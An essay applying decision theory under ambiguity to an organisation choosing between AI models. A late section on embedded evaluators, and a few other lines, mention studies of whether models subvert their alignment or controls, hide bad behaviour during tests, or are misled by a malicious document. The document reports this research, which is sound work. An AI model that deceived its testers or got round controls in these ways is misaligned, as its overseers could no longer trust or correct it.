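*Consequentialism* means that a person's preferences at any point depend only on what can still happen and the payoffs that would result. Missed payoffs, past actions and events that are now impossible don't matter.

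*Dynamic consistency* means that a person remains willing to carry out the plan that seemed best at the start.

Critics say that a rational person is both dynamically consistent and consequentialist. Anyone who is both, whatever they might learn before choosing, obeys the sure-thing principle. In the urn problem, suppose a person who prefers A to B and D to C will learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing between red and black. If it isn't yellow, dynamic consistency requires them to bet on red when yellow would have paid nothing and on black when it would have paid the prize. Consequentialism requires them to bet on the same colour in both cases, because what yellow would have paid no longer matters, so they can't meet both requirements.

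Al-Najjar and Weinstein try to show that an ambiguity-averse person will be embarrassed whichever property they give up. In their examples, the prize is $10, and the person uses maxmin and considers any number of black balls from 0 to 60 possible.

First, suppose the person always keeps to the original plan. For $3, they can buy the right to a $10 side payment if the ball is yellow. They then learn whether it is yellow, and if it isn't, they bet on red or black.

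| Plan | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|
| Don't buy, bet on red | $3.33 |
| Don't buy, bet on black | $0 |
| Buy for $3, bet on red | $0.33 |
| Buy for $3, bet on black | $3.67 |

The best plan is to buy the side payment and bet on black. If the side payment had cost $4, the best plan would have been not to buy it and to bet on red. So two people who have the same attitudes, know that the ball is red or black, and face the same prizes bet on different colours because of a cost that one of them has already paid, even though economics students are taught to ignore such costs.

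Siniscalchi replies that the sunk cost matters little in this example. It determines which plan is best at the start, but the later bets would still differ if one person got the side payment free and the other had no chance to buy it. This reply is fair, because the example shows that the person violates consequentialism, and the sunk cost mainly makes the violation sound worse.

Now suppose the person ignores the past and updates every probability in the set by Bayes' rule. Once they know that the ball isn't yellow, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3, so they bet on red. If they don't foresee this, they may pay a small fee for an arrangement that lets them plan for D. They would then switch to red and end up with C minus the fee, when they could have had C without paying. Siniscalchi agrees that this is irrational.

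Suppose instead that the person foresees the switch. They can choose between C and D now, or first learn, for free, whether the ball is yellow. If they choose now, they take D, worth $6.67. If they wait, they know they will end up with C, worth at least $3.33. So they refuse the free information, and would pay up to $3.33 to avoid it.

Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) write in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that people who lack dynamic consistency will usually accept a series of trades that together guarantee a loss, and may pay to remain uninformed.

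The organisation with two rival suppliers is open to both. Before the coin toss, the plan is worth 35. After the toss, the organisation would be buying one particular model that might be worth −20, so it prefers the weaker one. If it paid 2 units to arrange the toss and then backs out, it ends up with 28 for certain, when it could have had 30. If it foresees this, it would pay up to 5 units for its purchasing office to pick the supplier and keep the name secret, which would be hard to justify to an auditor.

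### Two out of three

Siniscalchi accepts that a theorist can keep any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency, and the freedom to describe every attitude to ambiguity, but not all three. In Siniscalchi's view, dropping one is a drawback that a reasonable person may accept, and the critics are expressing their own tastes about which to keep.

He also thinks that "information aversion" is the wrong name for refusing to learn whether the ball is yellow. Waiting brings information, but it also leaves the decision to a later self with different preferences, whereas choosing now lets the person commit to D. If they could commit to a complete plan in advance, free information would never make them worse off, because they could plan to ignore it.

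A variation shows the two effects separately. A person who chooses now can have only C (red or yellow) or B (black), but one who waits learns whether the ball is yellow and can bet on yellow if it is and on black if it isn't. If the person can commit to this plan, waiting is worth $6.67, twice the value of choosing now. If they can't, they know they will bet on red when the ball isn't yellow, so waiting is worth $3.33, the same as choosing now. Being unable to commit cancels the value of the information.

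Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated an appeal to commitment. They accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away cigarettes, because the craving will come regardless of what the smoker thinks, and that a player in a game may commit in order to influence an opponent. But a person who dislikes the consequences of a way of thinking about uncertainty can change it. Siniscalchi replies that the test of rationality already allows for reconsideration. If someone still has these preferences after reconsidering, calling the preferences inconsistent over time only describes them again.

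For individuals, the critics seem to have the stronger argument, because it is hard to defend paying to avoid a fact about a coloured ball. Paying to avoid information is less strange for an organisation, because the people who review an AI contract next year may be different from those who signed it, and may answer to someone else. Organisations routinely bind their successors with contracts, budgets and written policies. A hospital can decide before a trial which results would lead it to stop using a model, and require a full board vote to depart from that plan. The hospital can then use the results without leaving the decision to whoever is most nervous when they arrive.

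### Keeping the plan by changing the beliefs

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff instead give up consequentialism. Their rule discards some of the probabilities in the set so that the original plan remains the best. In the side-payment example, a person who planned to bet on black discards every possibility with fewer than 15 black balls. After they learn that the ball isn't yellow, red and black both have a worst-case chance of one third, so the person has no reason to abandon black. A person who never bought the side payment keeps the whole range of possibilities.

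Al-Najjar and Weinstein see this as distorting beliefs to suit a decision. Siniscalchi thinks the approach openly sets out to do this, but he has doubts of his own. Suppose the urn holds 30 red balls and at most 30 black ones, and the person learns that the ball drawn isn't yellow. If yellow would have paid nothing, they still treat any number of black balls from 0 to 30 as possible. If yellow would have paid the prize and they planned to bet on black, they must rule out every number except 30, which leaves no ambiguity. Ambiguity is supposed to reflect the quality of a person's information, but the information is the same in both cases.

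This is a poor model for an organisation. If a safety team dropped the less convenient failure rates because the firm had already bought the AI model, it would be doing what outside reviewers most often suspect. Keeping to a plan because the board agreed to it is easier to defend and doesn't require anyone to change their view of the evidence.

### Restricting the set of probabilities

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, keep both properties by limiting which sets of probabilities a maxmin chooser may use. They fix the order in which information will arrive and require the set to be "rectangular", meaning that it contains every combination of plausible probabilities for the next piece of news and plausible probabilities for what follows each possible piece of news. They prove that, when preferences at each stage follow maxmin, the chooser is dynamically consistent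 exactly when the set is rectangular and the chooser updates each probability in it by Bayes' rule.

This works because the worst case for the whole plan can now be built one stage at a time, from the same worst cases the person will consider when they reach each stage. They therefore have no reason to change the plan along the way.

The restriction can discard information the person has. Suppose an urn has 30 red balls and between 15 and 45 black ones, with yellow making up the rest of the 90, and the person will first learn whether the drawn ball is yellow. The smallest rectangular set containing these possibilities allows the probability of red to be anywhere from 20% to 56%, although the person knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. The lowest chance of winning Bet D falls from 67% to 44%, while that of Bet C stays at 50%, so the person now prefers C to D. As Epstein and Schneider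 acknowledge, the restriction secures consistency but reverses the choice that the theory was meant to explain.

In the example with two suppliers, a rectangular set must include the possibility that the first model is bad if the coin lands heads and the second is bad if it lands tails. The toss is then worth −20, and the organisation consistently prefers the weaker model. But this requires it to ignore the one thing the experts agree on, that exactly one of the methods works.

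Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which people learn things. If they will first learn whether the ball is red, the original set is rectangular and the enlarged one isn't. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should cover how to respond to any information, including information that is awkward for the theory.

Epstein and Schneider regard the Ellsberg urn as a special difficulty and think that consistency is natural where people are unsure mainly about the next step. In one of their examples, a quantity moves up or down by one each period, and the chance of a rise lies within an interval, which may be the same every period. An organisation using a hosted AI model that the supplier keeps updating is in a similar position, since a good year is weak evidence about the version it will be running next year. The example fits a model that never changes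 less well, because a rectangular set would include a failure rate of 1% this year and 12% the next, although the organisation believes that one rate applies to both.

Other rules face similar limits. Savochkin and colleagues study the smooth model when information arrives in two stages. Unless the ambiguity is confined to one stage, both properties can hold only if the beliefs have a special structure and ambiguity aversion stays constant when the same amount is added to every outcome, as with the exponential φ used earlier. In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) reach a related result for a wide class of models of consumption over time. If people value each stage by working backwards from later ones, their ambiguity aversion must be constant in this sense, under a standard assumption. That excludes the pattern Baillon and Placido found,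 in which people became less averse to ambiguity as they became better off.

*Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* (Hill, 2020) questions whether ambiguity aversion conflicts with dynamic consistency at all. The usual definition of dynamic consistency uses contingencies fixed by an outsider. Hill argues that, because dynamic consistency is about plans, it should apply to the contingencies a person envisages and plans for. The conflict then disappears, and people turn down information only when accepting it would compromise other information they had expected to receive. This reasonably limits the charge of inconsistency, since a firm that never expected an independent audit of its AI supplier has no plan for the audit to upset. But the argument doesn't help a board that knows the results will arrive in March and can already tell that it will misuse them.

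### When the evidence is too thin for a number

The main argument on the other side starts from the premise that a rational belief needs support from evidence or reasoning. When the evidence is thin, it doesn't support any one probability over nearby ones. Someone who picks a number anyway, and acts as though it were well founded, is therefore claiming to know something they don't.

Gilboa and colleagues illustrate this with a talk titled "Cydophines and Abordites". Suppose someone who has never heard either word has to estimate the probability that all cydophines are abordites. They could say 50%, because they have no reason to favour yes or no. But they could also consider four cases: all cydophines are abordites, all abordites are cydophines, the two classes are separate, or they partly overlap. Giving each case equal probability makes the answer 25%.

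Equal weights are no more reliable in the worked example. If the organisation gives the benign and bad hypotheses a weight of a half each, the capable model is worth 35 and the organisation buys it. Without learning anything new about the model, the organisation could split the bad hypothesis into two versions, one where the model leaks data and one where it makes unauthorised payments. If it then gives each of the three hypotheses a third, the model is worth about 17 and the organisation doesn't buy it.

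Consistent beliefs can still be unreasonable. Gilboa and colleagues point out that a person who is certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and remain certain whatever the evidence. They compare the axioms to the moral principle of treating equals equally, which is compatible with treating everyone badly. A rational person also has to fit their beliefs to the evidence, which sometimes conflicts with being consistent. There may then be no perfectly rational choice, and it makes sense to ask which choice is *more* rational.

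They see two common ways to act without inventing a number. One is to keep to a default unless there is good reason to leave it, as doctors do with common practice. The other is to build caution into the decision rule, as maxmin does. They admit that both have drawbacks, since defaults encourage status quo bias and maxmin violates the sure-thing principle. In the choice between AI models, both will usually favour the weaker model, which is already installed and has the narrower range.

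Supporters of ordinary expected utility, often called Bayesians, have a good answer about precision. The organisation only has to judge whether the probability of the bad hypothesis is above or below 54.5%, where the decision changes. It doesn't have to decide between 18% and 23%. It will act as though it had made that judgement about the threshold, whether or not it says so. A range of probabilities is also somewhat arbitrary, because someone has to decide whether to include 60%.

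A single probability can also reflect thin evidence through how quickly it changes. With a weight of 0.2 on the bad hypothesis, one serious failure in the first year would raise that weight to 0.75 and reduce the capable model's value from 68 to 7.5. For a model with a failure rate of 3.2% established over thousands of years of records, one more failure would barely change the estimate. The two models are equally attractive for the first year, but the organisation should watch the capable model much more closely and be ready to replace it.

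None of this establishes where the 0.2 should come from. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) concede this in *Rejoinder*. They credit Gilboa, Schmeidler and Truman Bewley with exposing real weaknesses in the Bayesian method, which does not explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one.

Thin evidence is a reason to use a range of probabilities, but not by itself a reason to be pessimistic about that range. Someone who judged every option by its *best* plausible case would also avoid inventing a probability, and would buy the capable model. A defender of ambiguity aversion needs a further premise, such as that unexpected losses do more harm than unexpected gains do good. That may well be true of a hospital, but it needs its own evidence. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with the critics that existing theories had not shown Ellsberg's choices to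 be rational, and proposes that rational people facing ambiguity should aim for robust choices instead of trying to avoid ambiguity. On this view, whether a choice is robust depends on the other options available, so someone who chooses robustly may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

### When an organisation chooses for other people

Most of these arguments concern a person who bears the results of their own bets. An organisation's AI failures often hurt patients, customers or bystanders, who had no part in the decision and may get none of the benefit.

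Gilboa and colleagues describe a public health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine would prevent deaths from a virus but would cause some deaths itself, and nobody knows either rate. With so many babies, some will probably die whatever the official decides. The official will have to face bereaved parents and perhaps lawsuits. He or she could hardly justify the decision to the parents with a probability chosen to satisfy a set of axioms.

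Duties to other people affect the choice in two ways, only one of which involves ambiguity aversion. The simpler effect, which doesn't involve it, is to increase the loss from a failure. If the 1,000 units in the worked example cover only the organisation's own losses, the organisation should add the harm to everyone else. With a total loss of *L* for each failure, the capable model is worth 100 − 0.032*L* on average and the weaker one 40 − 0.01*L*, so the weaker model is better once *L* exceeds about 2,700. An organisation that counts harm to outsiders may therefore choose the weaker model because its average value is higher, and this is probably the best explanation of many decisions that look like ambiguity aversion.

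The other effect is on how well the organisation can defend its choice afterwards. A patient's family, a court or a regulator can check a documented failure rate, but they can check an internal estimate of 0.2 only if the organisation can show how it reached the figure. People who may be harmed can fairly complain if those exposing them to the danger relied on a convenient guess. This is a reason to give less weight to estimates that nobody outside the organisation could verify, and it applies more strongly to a hospital than to an individual betting their own money.

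Ambiguity aversion can also be an excuse. Babies who die from the virus because the official withheld the vaccine are harmed as much as babies killed by the vaccine, but their parents are less likely to sue. Similarly, if the capable model's extra 60 units are tumours that the weaker model would miss, choosing the familiar model harms patients too, but those patients are harder to identify and won't appear in incident reports. An official who avoids the option that could produce a scandal may be protecting the institution more than the public. An organisation can check for this by asking whether it would make the same choice if both kinds of victim were equally able to complain.

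Organisations also contain people who disagree. If three directors assign the bad hypothesis probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the board has no single probability, and the average of 0.3 may be a figure none of them accepts. A range then describes the board's view accurately. But two of the three would buy the capable model, and applying maxmin to the range would give the most worried director a veto.

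### Does averaging over many decisions help?

A large organisation makes many choices, which seems to weaken the case for caution. Suppose it buys ten capable models over several years, from unrelated developers and for unrelated tasks, and each has an independent 20% chance of being bad. The ten would do worse on average than ten weaker models only if at least six were bad, which has about a 0.6% chance of happening. By always choosing the weaker model, the organisation gives up an average of 38 units a year on each purchase to avoid that unlikely result.

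This argument assumes that 20% is roughly right across the purchases. If the safety team is too optimistic about every new model, its errors won't cancel out over more purchases. But the organisation will find out, because after ten purchases it can see how many of the models were bad.

Averaging helps much less when an organisation runs many copies of one model, because if the capable model has a hidden fault, every copy has it. *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty Aversion* (Halevy and Feltkamp, 2005) works out the effect with Ellsberg's two urns. Suppose a person bets on red in two draws instead of one, winning $100 for each red ball, and the first ball is put back before the second draw. The person thinks every possible share of red balls in the unknown urn is equally likely.

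| Total prize | Known urn | Unknown urn |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| $100 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| $200 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Both urns pay $100 on average, but the highest and lowest payouts are more likely with the unknown urn, because a mix that is bad for the first draw is also bad for the second. Anyone who dislikes risk will therefore prefer the known urn, even if they use ordinary probabilities and have no ambiguity aversion. The same is true with more than two draws, or if the person thinks there is only a small chance of a second draw.

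Halevy and Feltkamp give the everyday example of a used car. The repair bill is the sum of the bills for many parts, all of which depend on how earlier owners treated the car, so a single decision exposes the buyer to many risks that tend to go wrong together. They suggest that people learn to avoid unknown odds in cases like this and apply the same rule to a bet on a single ball, where it no longer helps them. This resembles Al-Najjar and Weinstein's account of habits learned against opponents who can change the odds, but it requires no opponent.

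With two draws, this reasoning justifies giving up at most about 8 percentage points in the chance of winning each draw, because the same person would still choose the unknown urn over a known urn with 42 red balls in 100.

In the worked example, a hospital chain could install either the capable model at all its sites or a model with the same benefit and a documented failure rate of 3.2%. Both are worth 68 per site on average. The table gives the standard deviation of the yearly value per site, assuming that failures at different sites are independent once the failure rate is fixed.

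| Number of sites | Documented model | Copies of the capable model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 | 176 |
| 10 | 56 | 70 |
| 100 | 18 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 44 |

At one site, the two models are equally risky. As the chain grows, good and bad luck at different sites cancel out, and the documented model becomes very predictable. The spread for the capable model never falls below 44, because adding sites doesn't settle whether the bad hypothesis is true. With ten sites, the chance of three or more serious failures in one year is about 0.3% for the documented model and 2.2% for the capable one. A chain that would close after three failures in a year has a good reason to prefer the documented model, even if it is neutral towards ambiguity.

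If the models' faults were unrelated, buying a different capable model for each site would reduce the spread as quickly as the documented model does, but running many systems would cost more.

The table may also make the documented model look better than it is. A record of how often one copy fails does not show whether copies fail at the same time. If a single malicious document can mislead every copy that reads it, a failure rate of 3.2% could mean a 3.2% chance that all the sites fail together. The spread would then stay at 176 regardless of the number of sites. An organisation planning a large deployment should therefore ask the supplier for records of simultaneous failures as well as the overall rate.

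### One deployment or a policy

Refusing the capable model once does not violate any axiom, because the organisation may think the bad hypothesis is likely. The sure-thing argument applies to a pattern of choices, so it bears on a single deployment only if the organisation gives the bad hypothesis a weight of 0.2 and would still buy the model with the documented failure rate of 3.2%.

The argument from choices over time applies only if the chooser will make at least one more decision after learning something new. It doesn't apply to a hospital that must choose once, with no trial beforehand and no chance to switch later. Few AI purchases are like that, because suppliers update their models, contracts come up for renewal, and pilots produce results. Most organisations are therefore choosing a policy for a series of decisions. They can avoid the worst of the sunk-cost and information problems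 by deciding in advance which results would make them change models.

The best defence of caution for a first deployment is that the evidence is thin and nobody has a record to consult. This defence weakens with each further purchase, as the organisation learns how often its doubts about new models were justified. The argument that good and bad outcomes will average out grows stronger over the same period, but only across models with unrelated faults. If a chain installs one capable model at a hundred sites on the same day, the outcomes won't average out, because they all depend on whether that model is sound.

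## What caution costs, and what testing and partial use can save

An organisation that keeps the weaker model because it dislikes unknown odds is in effect insuring itself against the bad hypothesis. In the worked example, the weaker model leaves the organisation 50 units a year better off if the bad hypothesis is true and 60 units worse off if the benign one is. With a weight of 0.8 on the benign hypothesis and 0.2 on the bad one, the average loss is 0.8 × 60 = 48 and the average gain is 0.2 × 50 = 10, so the organisation gives up an average of 38 units a year.

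It therefore gives up 4.8 units for every unit of loss it expects to avoid. That could be sensible if a result of −20 would close the organisation, but otherwise few buyers would accept insurance on such terms. What it gives up is also easy to miss, because the accounts record a serious failure but not the work a better model would have done.

The organisation can reduce this cost by learning more before it chooses, or by giving the capable model only part of the work.

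### What a perfect test is worth

If a test could show for certain which hypothesis is true, the organisation would use the capable model under the benign hypothesis, for a value of 90, and the weaker model under the bad one, for a value of 30. The most value it should give up to run the test depends on its decision rule.

| Decision rule | Value without the test | Value with the test | Most it would pay |
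|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 68 | 78 | 10 |
| Maxmin over both hypotheses | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Maxmin, weight on the bad hypothesis from 0.1 to 0.6 | 30 | 54 | 24 |
| Smooth rule, *a* = 0.05 | 30 | 59 | 29 |

An organisation that averages would buy the capable model anyway, so the test changes its choice only if it shows that the model is bad. This happens with probability 0.2 and saves 50 units, so the test is worth 10 units.

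Without a test, the cautious organisations would keep the weaker model, so the test changes their choice only if it shows that the capable model is good. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, their average gain is 0.8 × 60 = 48, which is the 38 they were losing through caution plus the 10 that any organisation gains from the test. Under the smooth rule, the test is worth only 29, because the whole gain comes under the hypothesis where the organisation is already doing well, and a concave φ reduces the weight of gains there. A maxmin organisation with a range of weights uses the worst one, which puts 0.6 on the capable model being bad and leaves a 40% chance of gaining 60.

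An organisation that applies maxmin over both hypotheses assumes that the test will bring bad news. It would then keep the weaker model, as it would have without the test, so it won't pay one unit for the test. It would accept the test for free, unlike the people in the previous section who refused free information.

These values are per year. If the result stayed valid for five years, an organisation that averages could pay up to 50 units for it, but the result would go out of date much sooner if the supplier updated its model every few months.

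Real audits also miss things. Suppose an audit always passes a good model but catches a bad one only half the time. This audit is worth 5 units to an organisation that averages. For an organisation using the smooth rule with *a* = 0.05, a plan to buy the capable model if it passes is worth 36, or 6 more than the weaker model. But after a pass, the bad hypothesis still has a weight of 11%, and this organisation rejects the capable model at any weight above about 8%. So it would pay for the audit and then keep the weaker model even if the capable one passed.

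The plan looked better beforehand because the audit might have caught a bad model, and once the model passes, that protection is gone. If the organisation can commit to acting on a pass, the audit is worth up to 6 units, but if it will reconsider afterwards, the audit is worthless unless the auditors would catch at least about two thirds of bad models. A board should therefore ask whether a pass would change its decision before it orders an audit.

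### Evaluators inside the developers

Buyers can't see much of the best evidence about a model, because it is inside the company that built it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators in. Under these arrangements, the developer provides access and staff time and gives up some confidentiality, and buyers of its models get whatever information the evaluators can publish.

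The summer's incidents strengthened the argument for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Those tests also don't check the company's own controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

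On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto the findings. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

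Independent evaluation addresses the problem of sellers keeping quiet about bad results. A buyer has less reason to treat silence as bad news if an independent evaluator has seen the evidence and the seller cannot suppress the conclusion. But evaluators who know as much as the company may still not know enough about the model.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives early results on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Even publishing all of that evidence would not have provided a perfect test, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it showed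 overall.

METR also examined an earlier risk report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A buyer could put less weight on the worst hypotheses because of METR's judgment that the risks were low, but that judgment is not a measured failure rate.

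OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. The team will examine whether training rewards such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal them. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.

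The terms vary between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. It will see the raw reasoning of a handful of models, but calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. It will report which requests for access OpenAI declined, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

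OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics consider the pilot a retreat from that promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, objects that only two of the assessors seem allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

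The limits on evaluators' conversations with employees may matter more than they seem to, because employees can tell evaluators where to look. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms, which let Apollo publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

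The right to report refusals and redactions helps buyers, who can then treat a heavily redacted report as weaker evidence. The ban on publishing results about internal models hardly affects buyers, since they cannot buy those models, but it matters to anyone worried about what the company does with them.

None of these evaluations measures how often the capable model misreads a hospital's scans, so the hospital still needs a trial on its own cases. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. They could provide evidence for or against a hypothesis that a hospital cannot check, such as that the model hides its bad behaviour during tests.

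### The learning trap

An organisation can also learn about a model by using it. If it rejects the capable model because the odds are unknown, it will have no new evidence about them next year and will reject the model again for the same reason.

Statisticians and economists study this kind of problem as a *multi-armed bandit*, named after a row of slot machines. A player chooses one machine, or arm, in each round. Each play gives a payout and evidence about how well that machine pays on average. It can therefore make sense to try an unfamiliar machine that looks slightly worse than a familiar one, since the player can keep playing it if it turns out well and drop it if it doesn't.

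Suppose the bad hypothesis has a weight of 0.6, so the capable model is worth 24 on average, compared with 30 for the weaker one. Suppose also that a year of carefully logged use would show which hypothesis is true. Compared with using the weaker model for two years, trying the capable one loses an average of 6 units in the first year and gains an average of 0.4 × 60 = 24 in the second. An organisation that goes by averages should try the capable model, as it should at any weight on the bad hypothesis up to about 0.71.

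The organisation that uses maxmin with weights from 0.1 to 0.6 should also try the capable model. At its worst weight, 0.6, the trial is worth 24 + 54 = 78 over the two years, against 60 for staying with the weaker model. If it looked only one year ahead, it would always choose the weaker model, so planning ahead can free a moderately cautious organisation from the trap. Planning ahead doesn't help an organisation that uses maxmin over both hypotheses. That organisation plans for the worse hypothesis, expects −20 in the first year and 30 in the second, and so never tries the capable model.

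Research on bandit problems finds the same tendency in more realistic settings. Li (2019), in *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors*, shows that under maxmin, the incentive to try an arm weakens as that arm becomes more ambiguous and strengthens as the other arms do. Under ordinary risk, by contrast, a wider spread of possible payoffs can make an arm more attractive to someone who is free to abandon it. Li suggests that ambiguity may explain why people experiment too little with new technologies. The result implies that an organisation should become more willing to try the capable model once it starts to doubt the weaker model's record.

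*Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (Pourbabaee, 2021) studies a choice between a safe arm with a known return and an arm whose return is either high or low. Random noise hides the return, and the decision-maker is unsure how the noise behaves. One example is a doctor choosing between a well-tested treatment and a recently discovered one.

In Pourbabaee's two-period illustration, the safe arm pays 1 and the uncertain arm pays 0 or 2, plus noise that averages either −0.5 or 0.5. In the last period, a cautious chooser assumes the noise is unfavourable and uses the uncertain arm only if 2*p* − 0.5 is more than 1, where *p* is the probability that the arm is good. That means *p* must be above 75%. If the noise averaged zero, the threshold would be 50%. In the first period, the chooser also worries that favourable noise would make good results weaker evidence that the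 arm is good.

In the full model, the decision-maker again uses the uncertain arm only while *p* is above a threshold, and the threshold rises with ambiguity aversion. It rises further if an expert can provide clear information about the arm, probably because the decision-maker can then learn about the arm without using it. Outside evaluators could therefore make cautious organisations slower to adopt a capable model, at least until the evaluators' reports arrive.

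The expert is most valuable when the decision-maker is inclined to use the uncertain arm but has no strong evidence for it. The worked example has a similar pattern, which suggests that an organisation should pay most for an audit when it is close to changing its mind. For an organisation that averages, a perfect test is worth 10 when the weight on the bad hypothesis is 0.2, about 27 at the break-even weight of 0.545, and 6 at 0.9.

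Some laboratory evidence suggests that people experiment too little and spend too much on tests. Anderson (2012) asked people to value arms in six two-armed bandits using the Gittins index, which is roughly the sure payment per round that would be as good as having the arm available. Their valuations were significantly below the optimal ones, so they undervalued what they could learn by playing. But they paid significantly more than the optimal amount to be told an arm's true average. Ambiguity aversion predicts both errors. In the worked example, the smooth organisation turns down a model worth 68 on average, but would pay 29 for a test that is worth 10 to an organisation that averages.

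Experiments are easier to justify under other theories of ambiguity. Gans (2025), in *Knightian Uncertainty and Bayesian Entrepreneurship*, uses Truman Bewley's theory, in which a person facing ambiguity may be unable to rank some options. Gans finds that the main predictions of Bayesian theories about how entrepreneurs experiment still hold.

Learning by use can also go badly wrong. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a "trap bandit" with two arms, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In a risky version of the world, the arm with the higher chance of reward also has a small chance of losing 1,000. Bayesian learning programs that initially gave the safe version a high probability kept choosing that arm and lost 1,000 many times. Infra-Bayesian programs instead follow a rule like maxmin.

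The trap works because the ordinary results are misleading. The better arm earns about 0.4 more per play, so a 0.04% chance of losing 1,000 would cancel its advantage. If the chance were 0.1%, the arm would be a bad choice, but a player would on average play about a thousand times before the first such loss. An organisation that judges a capable model by its good months could make the same mistake.

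### Slow adoption or learning by use

Similar considerations apply to how fast a society should adopt AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to be harmful, while society learns about the risks over time. In their model, the best path is gradual adoption that typically starts slowly and speeds up later. Firms adopt too fast if others bear part of the damage. For example, they note that AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

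They also find that if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth makes slower adoption optimal, because the possible damage grows along with the benefits. Quartz reported that part of the argument for going slowly is that switching back is easier before many industries depend on the technology.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that such conclusions depend on how regulators learn about harms. If they learn only from real use, delay postpones the knowledge as well as the benefits, which generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without putting AI on the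 market.

The worked example shows each side's assumptions. Suppose an organisation plans ten years ahead and will learn which hypothesis is true after one year, but only if someone is using the capable model. A small trial gives that model a tenth of the work, is as informative as full use, and is easy to end.

| Plan | Average value if the organisation can switch back | Average value if full adoption is permanent |
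|---|---|---|
| Adopt the capable model fully now | 770 | 680 |
| Wait a year and learn from others | 732 | 732 |
| Run a small trial for a year, then decide | 736 | 736 |
| Keep the weaker model and never learn | 300 | 300 |

Immediate adoption is best if the organisation can switch back. Otherwise, waiting and a small trial are both better, because a 20% chance of ten years at −20 is too great a risk. This supports Acemoglu and Lensman's caution. But waiting works only if other organisations adopt first. If they all wait for one another, nobody learns anything and each ends up with 300, which is the danger Gans is concerned about.

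A small trial does nearly as well as fast adoption and avoids most of the loss from a permanent mistake. Gans's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in Project Syndicate, similarly favours small-scale experiments over a pause while people can still limit the damage. The trial's advantage over waiting is only 4 units here, so it would disappear if the trial were expensive to run or took much longer to produce results.

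A hospital can return to its old model in an afternoon, but it cannot undo an injury the new one caused. For frequent and limited harms, such as billing errors, early use provides evidence without doing much damage, and Gans's argument is convincing. For a rare disaster that would end the organisation or do lasting damage to a society, early use gives little warning, and what people learn from the disaster comes too late to help them.

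Regulators could treat these cases separately. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends that, by default, regulators review and update their rules for new technologies as they learn. This is much like Koh and Sanguanmoo's limit on development, which rises as the regulator learns more. Where a technology might cause extreme harm, the paper recommends first specifying that harm and then using scenarios to plan for it before it happens.

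### Sharing the work

An organisation could send some cases to the capable model and the rest to the weaker one. *Minimax regret* is a natural rule for deciding how many to send to each. Regret is the shortfall from the best available choice, and under this rule the organisation chooses the split whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret if benign | Regret if bad | Largest regret |
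|---|---|---|---|
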